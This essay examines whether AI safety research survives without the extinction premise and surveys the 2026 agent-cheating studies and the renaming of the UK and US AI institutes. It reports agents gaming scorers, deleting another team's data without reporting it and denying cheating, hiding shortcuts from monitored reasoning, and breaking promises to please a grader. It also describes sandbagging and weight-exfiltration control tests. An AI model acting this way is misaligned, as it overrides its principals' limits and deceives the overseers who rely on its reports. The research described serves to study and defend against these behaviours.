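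The same distinction applies to extinction. *Unsolved Problems* leaves the subject mostly implicit, though Hendrycks discussed it openly elsewhere. A useful test is whether the listener would decide differently after learning the real motive. A hospital that buys an honest model gets the same product whatever its developer thinks about extinction. But a minister who pays for research on patient safety might object if they learned that the team chose its experiments to prevent an AI takeover. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) warned that lawmakers who miss the "subtext" of the AI debate may misjudge its consequences.

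Organisations that hide a motive may also lose it. Some effective altruists worry that AI safety organisations will recruit with milder reasons, fill up with people who have only those reasons, and gradually forget the original purpose. One of them had met graduates of an AI safety course who didn't seem to know that anyone was concerned about existential risk. Organisations that meant only to give different reasons for their work could end up dropping existential risk from the work itself, without anybody deciding to.

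Soares thinks frankness is also more persuasive. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and dismiss the worry as shameful. The website for his book with Yudkowsky offers some support. Its page *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. However, authors choose their own endorsements, so this shows only that some sceptics will listen. Campaigners' results with lawmakers would be better evidence.

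Open warnings don't guarantee trust either, because a listener who expects a hidden motive can find one in them as easily as in discreet ones. The Decoder reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and of undermining startups with exaggerated warnings.

The candour argument limits what people who fear extinction can honestly tell others. It does not apply to researchers who never had that fear, such as a statistician who makes classifiers cope with noisy data.

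### Safety as harm reduction

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer what they call the Safety Conception, under which AI safety covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They contrast it with two narrower definitions, the Catastrophic Conception, which restricts the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

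They argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates problems with a common cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. The Catastrophic Conception also encourages gatekeeping. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that claimed its results would apply to future systems would count as doing AI safety. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license the largest models, although both might prevent harm.

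The Safety Conception still excludes research that isn't primarily about reducing harm, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve political representation. But the definition would change how the field works. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study bias and researchers who study catastrophe to publish in the same places, AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

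Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. They argue that such risks would lose only their automatic priority, and that work on them would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that the broad definition would reduce harm most effectively is partly circular. They compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition. In the community with the broad definition, people choose projects by how much harm they expect them to prevent, so it does well. A real community with the same definition might choose projects that are fashionable or easy to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is easier to assess. A funder who favors such work because it is easier to assess could neglect failures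 that appear only when AI is more capable than its overseers.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a funder who accepts the broad definition has $5 million and two proposals. The first would almost certainly fix a hiring program that unfairly rejects 20,000 qualified people a year. The second would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one in a hundred million, which saves 80 lives on average. If the true reduction is one in ten billion, it saves less than one life on average.

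Both proposals count as AI safety. To choose between them, the funder has to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death, and whether extinction is worse than eight billion deaths because it also prevents future generations. The funder also has to pick one of the two probabilities, although they differ by a factor of a hundred and no experiment is likely to settle which is right. These are much the same questions that divided the field. The definition keeps the funder from rejecting either proposal unread, but gives little help with the choice.

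This definition can also mislead a funder who wants to reduce harm, because it classifies research by its aim rather than its effect. If Nielsen is right, some work on RLHF counts as AI safety even though it increased the danger. A method that prevents accidents wouldn't count if its inventor cared only about accuracy.

A broad field also doesn't require every funder to have broad interests. A cancer charity can specialise without claiming that other diseases aren't medicine. A funder who specialises in existential risk has good reason to ask whether an experiment on today's models will help much in understanding future ones, since that is what the funder is paying for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice is still useful to such a funder, who could judge this without relying on the applicant's claims and then support the best experiments even if the application never mentions extinction.

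## Which research survives without the existential premise

Judging whether a single project depends on the fear of extinction is easier than judging a whole field. One can drop the premise that future AI could threaten humanity and see what reasons for doing the project remain. This test must remove only existential risk, so fraud, bad medical advice and a terrorist attack that kills a million people are all still worth preventing.

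The table shows the results of this test for six lines of work. The answers are judgements, and a specialist could reasonably dispute some of those in the last column.

| Line of work | Reason that remains | Measure of success | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in web pages | Criminals attack AI products now | Hardly changes, as long as mass-casualty attacks still count | Stays high |
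| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | Engineers want to trace errors, and regulators want explanations of decisions | An explanation has to help fix a fault, but needn't expose a model that is trying to deceive | Falls for the most ambitious work |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Governments fear terrorists and hostile states | Same for weapons and hacking; tests of whether a model could escape or speed up AI research need a new justification | Stays high for weapons and hacking, falls for the rest |
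| Oversight of systems abler than their overseers | Experts are expensive, and people can't read all the code that agents write | Cheap supervisors have to match experts, so subjects without experts matter less | Falls |
| Detection of hidden aims | Customers need to know when an agent has cheated them | Catching common cheating is enough; catching a model that waits for its chance is optional | Falls, but less than it would have a few years ago |
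| Willingness to be shut down | Operators need to stop faulty agents | The off-switch has to work, whatever the model would prefer | Falls furthest |

All six keep some reason to exist, so rejecting the extinction argument isn't enough to justify closing any of them.

Research on resisting hostile inputs needs almost no change without the existential premise. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets chemical-weapons help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A shop with a chatbot might accept that rate, but a government worried about nerve agents wouldn't. The risk of mass murder is enough to justify the government's stricter standard, without assuming any existential risk.

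Dangerous-capability tests are harder to divide than they look. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one chapter on misuse, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and another on loss of control, which covers whether AI is speeding up AI research. An official who rejected the existential premise might keep only the first chapter, but that would also cut the second chapter's assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", which anyone who buys the model would want to see.

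Interpretability attracts people for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who explained the field's popularity in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The field would probably survive without the extinction argument, but its hardest goal, explaining a model that might be hiding something, might not. Such an explanation has to hold up against a system with a reason to defeat it, and few customers would pay for that. A developer who only wants to know why a model misreads invoices can check an explanation by using it to fix the fault.

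Research on whether systems are willing to be shut down depends most on the existential premise. An operator can stop an ordinary program by ending its process. Willingness matters only if a system can anticipate the shutdown and interfere with it, which is a small version of the loss-of-control scenario. But resistance to shutdown may have an ordinary explanation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper by two Google DeepMind researchers on whether such resistance reflects self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. If ambiguous instructions are the cause, any software company has a reason to fix them.

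Staffing gives a rough check on the table. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", adjusting models by optimising their output. Most of the industry funds this work, and it would clearly survive without the existential premise. The estimate for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is 10 to 50. Charities and governments are among its funders.

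### What researchers measured in 2026

Research on detecting hidden aims would have done much worse on this test a few years ago. When Hendrycks and colleagues wanted an example of deceiving a monitor in 2021, they had to use a case from Volkswagen. In 2026, several groups published measurements from AI systems.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. One agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

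GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan lists the test under "Loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks, but also wants businesses to use the results when choosing a model. The team that lost its file has good reason to care about the cheating rate however the test is classified.

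The British institute found cheating in a setting where it matters to national security. In July 2026 it published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models that had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese report on the test. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs. Some models searched the internet for a published solution, and others attacked systems outside the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

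This makes the lines of work in the table less independent. A model that looks up the answer seems better at hacking than it is, so the institute's staff check runs by hand before publishing scores. An official who cares only about cyberattacks still needs research on detecting dishonest models, because the capability tests are unreliable without it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

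If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would have become 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. A team that cared only about how its product looked might have welcomed the drop in suspicious wording.

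The most careful of these experiments tests models' motives. Developers train models with a grader, an automated process that scores each answer. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues its developers' intentions behaves identically to one that pursues a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

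The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a snapshot of OpenAI's o3 taken during training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They used documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its instructions, or recognise it as a test. Both copies then got a coding task in which they could either finish the job or keep an explicit promise to a supervisor.

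With a snapshot from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. To check whether the later model had simply become more suggestible, the researchers tested snapshots with trivial preferences about coding style. Across 14 evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more, while their responses to preferences held by anyone else changed comparatively little.

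Google's run was small and "not part of any production model", and the o3 snapshots came from a run without safety training, so neither result gives a failure rate for a product people can buy. Gray Swan's figures come closest to doing so. The other two experiments are better evidence about what causes the failures.

Companies that run teams of AI agents also have a commercial reason to study how cheating spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. A third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Companies may therefore need to delete bad work from the record as well as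 reject it.

### What the measurements leave open

The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a natural inference from Gray Swan's figures. The inference has some support. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But "larger problems" could mean anything from a deleted file to human extinction.

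Most known failures of AI agents are small. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, sorted by a language model, and rates 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports. People are more likely to post about serious failures than trivial ones, and they can't report sabotage they never noticed. The collection is good evidence that agents often exceed their instructions, but it is a poor guide to how bad the worst cases could get.

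The o3 experiment doesn't show why the model sided with the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Their method gives the same result in both cases. The usual extinction argument is mostly about the second kind of model, which behaves well until it no longer has to. The British institute similarly cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

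Someone who doubts the extinction argument would also go too far in citing the 0.8% rate as proof that developers can solve the problem. A low cheating rate alone doesn't show whether a model is more honest or better at recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a choice between users and graders as a test, and then submitted the code that users preferred.

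The 2026 results therefore make it more believable that training can produce aims nobody intended, which is one premise of the extinction argument. They are much weaker evidence on whether such a system would seek power, or whether people could still correct it if it did. They matter more to the question of whether the field can be separated from existential risk, because a sceptic can now fund work on hidden aims on the grounds that agents cheat their users, without first accepting the rest of the extinction argument.

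### How the communities divide in practice

Even if people with different fears need much of the same research, they mostly don't do it together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are by looking at who writes papers with whom.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the safety group or within the ethics group. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. When Roytburg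 and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 90.7%.

The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure probably overstates how clean it is. In the same study, 51% of the authors in that network had used terms from both lists. Like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the study also leaves out forums and preprints. Both sort papers by topic rather than by why they were written, so a paper on jailbreaks presumably counts as safety whether its author worries about extinction or credit-card fraud.

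Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Dropping the existential premise would answer the first complaint but not the second, so it might not unite the two groups.

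Arb Research draws the boundary differently, defining AI safety in its third annual review as technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". The review leaves out misuse, policy, general capability tests, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. That excludes much of what people now call AI security, but it does include defences against jailbreaks and research on poisoned training data. The review has about 800 links, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

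So the review omits much of the work that a government would keep first if it rejected the existential premise. The reviewers had a practical reason to leave work out, since even the shortened list is too long for most people to read. But newcomers looking up "AI safety" would get different pictures of the field depending on where they started. They would see hardly any weapons tests in the review, and a great deal about noisy data but very little about extinction in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383 papers.

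According to Transformer, people who worry about extinction are distant from other researchers partly because of how they organise their work. Many of them publish on forums, rely on a small circle of donors, and live and socialise with each other in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Academics also kept away for a long time, and Saphra compared their suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". This has changed quickly, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

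Working this way saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. People who already know each other can also start a project without weeks of vetting. But fewer outsiders check the work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of critics compares research on scheming to studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language saw more of it than was there.

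That criticism is most serious for research on hidden aims, because a researcher who expects rogue AI may read too much into one alarming transcript. The best protection is a comparison like the one Højmark and colleagues made between two copies of a model that differ only in what they believe. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked the transcripts they print, but their main result doesn't depend on those transcripts. Researchers who don't fear extinction could also repeat the experiment, which is one of the better practical arguments for having more of them in the field.

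Dropping the existential premise would make the field somewhat less insular. Recruiting would sound less like religion, and people who don't expect superintelligence within two years would have more time for peer review. But the insularity has other causes too. Krueger found that safety researchers outside academia also avoided conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, or didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.

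### Safetywashing

Some of the research that appeals to everyone may measure only how capable models are in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety, and tests how often benchmarks allow this.

They gathered the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to the single number that captured the most variation between models, about three-quarters of it. They calculated how closely that number tracked each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as their general ability does, and one near 0 means that it measures something else.

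Roughly half the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements about everyday situations. A company could therefore report progress on both by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. More capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge because they knew more about making weapons. For tests of whether a model's confidence is justified, the result depended on the formula. Scores improved steeply with ability on a common measure that also rewards accuracy, but barely improved on one that assesses confidence alone. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities.

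The cheating measurements of 2026 look better by this standard. In the o3 run, more training for capabilities made the model side with its grader more, so that failure doesn't go away as models improve. The British institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on its ability. Gray Swan's results are less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates and are also among the most capable, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than open models from much smaller companies. Ren's calculation would be easy to repeat on the 20 models in Gray Swan's test.

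A field that gave up the existential premise would probably be more exposed to safetywashing in this sense. Its natural goals include correct answers and good performance on corrupted data, and more capable models often improve on both without any help from safety researchers. The field would also have less reason to care, since a hospital that gets fewer wrong diagnoses benefits whether the improvement came from a safety team or a bigger model. Without the existential premise, safetywashing wastes part of a research budget, but for someone who thinks that more capable AI is the danger, it is much worse, because money meant to reduce the risk may be increasing it.

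Believing the existential premise hasn't reliably stopped researchers from choosing convenient measures either. The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticised were already part of AI safety when many of its researchers feared extinction, and Nielsen criticises RLHF, which some of those researchers developed, on similar grounds.

Transformer uses "safety-washing" in another sense, for a kind of image management in which executives warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then present their own company as the responsible one that has to build it first. This depends on the fear of catastrophe, so a field concerned only with reliability would be less useful to a company that wants to sound like humanity's protector. Such a field would also be more likely to mistake better products for safer ones. It could guard against this mistake by adopting Ren's correlation test, which works the same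 way for people who have never worried about extinction.

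## Government bodies that dropped the word "safety"

Officials removed the word "safety" from the names of four government bodies. No government announced that it would stop working on extinction risk, so critics had to guess what else had been dropped. Enough time has passed to compare some of those guesses with what the bodies did next.

The official accounts in the table come from Kyle's letter to the select committee about AISI, the U.S. Department of Commerce statement on CAISI, the UK government's press release on the international network, and NIST's announcement about its consortium.

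| Body and date | Official reason | Dropped | Added or stressed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, 14 February 2025 | The name better fits serious risks with security implications, and what the public expects | Bias and freedom of speech | A criminal misuse team; a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed | Work on weapons and cyberattacks; attention to risks from the models themselves |
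| CAISI, 3 June 2025 | "Censorship and regulations" had held innovators back | Nothing named | Comparisons of American and rival AI; searches for backdoors in rivals' systems; resistance to foreign regulation | Its place within NIST; voluntary agreements with companies |
| International network, December 2025 | Changing priorities and the pace of AI development | Nothing named | Britain as coordinator | All ten members; shared work on evaluation |
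| NIST consortium, 29 May 2026 | Broader goals, including innovation and adoption | Nothing named | Promotion of American AI; a call for new members | Much of its earlier work |

Only Kyle named subjects that a body would stop working on. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but he didn't name any standard he was removing. The only way to find out what the two American bodies and the network dropped is to look at their work.

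### What critics thought would go

Kyle announced the British name change in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris. Observers were therefore ready to see the new name as a change of policy, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Kyle had justified the cut by appealing to public expectations, but his letter cited no survey. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact,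 a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

The Center for AI Policy was less concerned about bias and had little objection to the new name. It thought some people now understood "AI safety" to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject, and it told American policymakers that copying the British name would be fine. But it objected to the new focus, which it read as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator, and wanted the American institute to keep studying both misuse and systems that fail on their own.

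Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, focused on AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the science arm of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would let military AI systems be approved before they were ready, and wanted safety evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the institute still paid too much attention to risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, the think tank's head of digital policy for Britain and the EU, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

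Birtwistle said the government had committed to tackling a range of social harms through the institute, but Bhatti said its focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks", so dropping bias from its remit changed little. Rishi Sunak included "social harms like bias and misinformation" in the remit when he founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, but neither critic named a project on bias that the institute had started and then stopped. There is therefore much better evidence that ministers narrowed the official remit than that they ended a substantial body of work.

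### Loss of control stayed on the British agenda

The Center for AI Policy's worry is the easiest to check, because the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* after the renaming. It lists six areas of risk. Three of them (cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime) mostly involve people who misuse AI. The other three are autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, where harm often has no human perpetrator. The agenda also describes teams that work on safeguards, control and alignment.

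The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could escape human control. It built 50 tasks to test the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model must smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another AI that is watching for this. The team also planned tests for three kinds of sandbagging. A model might misbehave so rarely that a short test misses it, wait to misbehave until a date after testing would have ended, or do badly on purpose whenever it recognises a test. To illustrate the first kind, if a model misbehaved in one run out of 1,000, a test of 200 runs would find nothing about 82% of the time.

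The control team builds imitations of the computer systems inside AI companies and gives a model two jobs there, a main job that is an ordinary request and a side job that is an act of subversion it must hide from whatever is monitoring it. The team chose to test stealing model weights, stealing other secrets, setting up a rogue copy of an AI inside the company, and sabotaging safety research. It aims to find precautions that remain sufficient as AI approaches superintelligence.

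Alignment is furthest from what most people would call security. The alignment team wants AI systems to stay honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". It looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has settled into a stable result. One candidate training process is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. The team hoped to solve this problem and then test experimentally whether real training settles in the way the proofs require. A government would have little reason to employ people to do this if it regarded superintelligence as science fiction.

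*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, from the AI Security Institute, describes the team's subject as systems that are not under human control and that pursue a course of action which "could lead to egregious harm". It adds that no known technical remedy is reliable past AGI.

The institute carried on with this work after publishing the agenda. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned at the launch that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also quotes Kyle. Five months after removing "safety" from the institute's name, he called it crucial to ensure that the technology was "behaving in our interests". In February 2026 the institute announced the project's first 60 grants. In May it published a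 report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and in July it released the tests in which, as Constantin reported, all five models cheated.

The AI Security Institute's researchers kept their problem but framed it in security terms, which helps explain how the work fitted under the new name. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute describes the Alignment Project as studying how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security" even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. The first question is about control and the second about alignment. In both, a misaligned model is a threat to the country, much like a hostile state or a criminal gang.

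Staff may have mattered as much as wording. Irving was lead author on the 2018 debate proposal that the alignment team relies on, and he had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who led the international report that Kyle cited when he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves. Because ministers kept these people on, the institute was likely to do alignment research whatever its name.

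The human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa was much more pessimistic in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*. Rachovitsa argued that AISI and CAISI "now focus only on security risks", which the article defines as external threats and malicious actors. By that definition the claim is wrong about AISI, which also studies models that sabotage research on their own initiative. Rachovitsa also doubted that the new agenda left much room for work on societal resilience and human influence, although the agenda gives each its own programme. In the human influence programme, for example, researchers have people and chatbots play a game in which a detective chats with another player, who may be lying, to work out that player's gender. The institute connects this to loss of control because a system trying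 to escape its overseers might first have to deceive them.

Outsiders can't be sure how much of each kind of work the institute does. It can't publish the full scope of its research because some of it is sensitive, and a list of teams doesn't show how staff divide their time. The balance could have shifted from misalignment towards misuse without outsiders noticing.

### What happened to bias

No research area in the new agenda covers bias. The closest items are plans to find out whether AI deceives some groups of people more easily than others and to track how AI affects the labour market.

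Rachovitsa's evidence is stronger here. The institute had replaced the phrase "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials. It had also removed references to "unequal outcomes", harm to individual welfare, and public accountability. Someone who studies resilience will ask whether society can cope, rather than who gets hurt. They could therefore overlook a hiring program that turns down qualified women, because British society can cope with it even though the women are harmed.

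Kyle had left bias to other programmes in his department, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checks that organisations can use to adopt AI responsibly). But AISI's special advantage is early access to the most advanced models, and Kyle didn't mention any other programme with that access. Researchers can still find bias after a model's release, but by then millions of people may be using it.

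The agenda still leaves room for some harms that involve no attacker, such as chatbots that encourage delusions and market crashes caused by trading agents. The human influence team studies one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots and the effects of AI advice on wellbeing, and the resilience team tracks instability in markets where many AI agents interact. Bias and free speech, which ministers had singled out, were the most politically divisive subjects in the old remit, and that explains their removal better than the dictionary meaning of "security" does.

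The British renaming narrowed the scope of work on present harms rather than on extinction risk. Researchers in AI ethics lost the most, and many of them had complained that talk of extinction took attention away from those harms.

### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister about self-improving AI. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) explains that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that as a result the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

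Burnham read the directors' conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

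Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own to be doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3. These figures are good evidence that AI is improving quickly and that the pace has picked up, but they come from a narrow set of hacking tasks, which give only indirect evidence of how well a model could design its own successor.

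Burnham responded by bringing back the word that Kyle had removed. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises to put "AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda" when Britain chairs that group of large economies in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject. Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
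- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is close to a definition of alignment, with protection against loss of control added. Misuse comes last on the list, and bias isn't on it. Burnham also asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries "to help ensure the safety of frontier AI models".

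The AI Security Institute never entirely stopped using the word "safety", so Rachovitsa overstated the change in claiming that Britain was erasing the vocabulary of AI safety altogether. The institute's research agenda describes it as the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security", and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft "to strengthen frontier AI safety".

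Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" but didn't use the word "extinction" in his published statement. He told the committee that it was not "all doom" and linked his warning to a cyberattack that had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. An official who rejects the extinction argument could accept every guardrail on the list. The government therefore took up the central technical worry of people who fear extinction without publicly adopting their main reason for it.

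The security institute did not lose interest in loss of control after its renaming. Its most prominent warning, issued twenty-one months later, was about that risk. This doesn't prove that the renaming was harmless. An institute still called "safety" might have done more work on alignment, and the incidents of 2026 would have given any testing body something alarming to report.

### What the American centre does

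CAISI's instructions leave less room for such work. Lutnick gave it six tasks, which cover voluntary standards, tests for national-security risks, comparisons of American and foreign AI, the security of adversaries' systems, coordination with other agencies, and the defence of American interests against foreign regulation. The list does not include alignment, loss of control or bias.

Lutnick wanted CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, a task close to research on hidden aims. Methods that expose a trigger phrase planted by a foreign programmer might also help to expose bad behaviour that arose in training without anyone planting it. But Lutnick directed CAISI's attention to foreign models, and an American model that deceives its American developer would be at least as serious a problem for the American public.

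By 2026 CAISI was doing much of what a safety institute would do. MeriTalk's *NIST renames AI consortium, seeks new members* describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an online reference page and a weaker source, counts six technical teams in April 2026, including ones for chemical and biological risks, cyber risks and the security of AI agents, and mentions 17 assignments under President Trump's AI Action Plan. The team names fit Lutnick's list fairly well and suggest that testing continued, but they don't show whether anyone at CAISI studies the goals a misaligned model might have.

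The order to focus on "demonstrable risks" may also be less restrictive now than it looked in 2025. Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an official could say that at least a small version of loss of control has been demonstrated, and could study it under the existing mandate.

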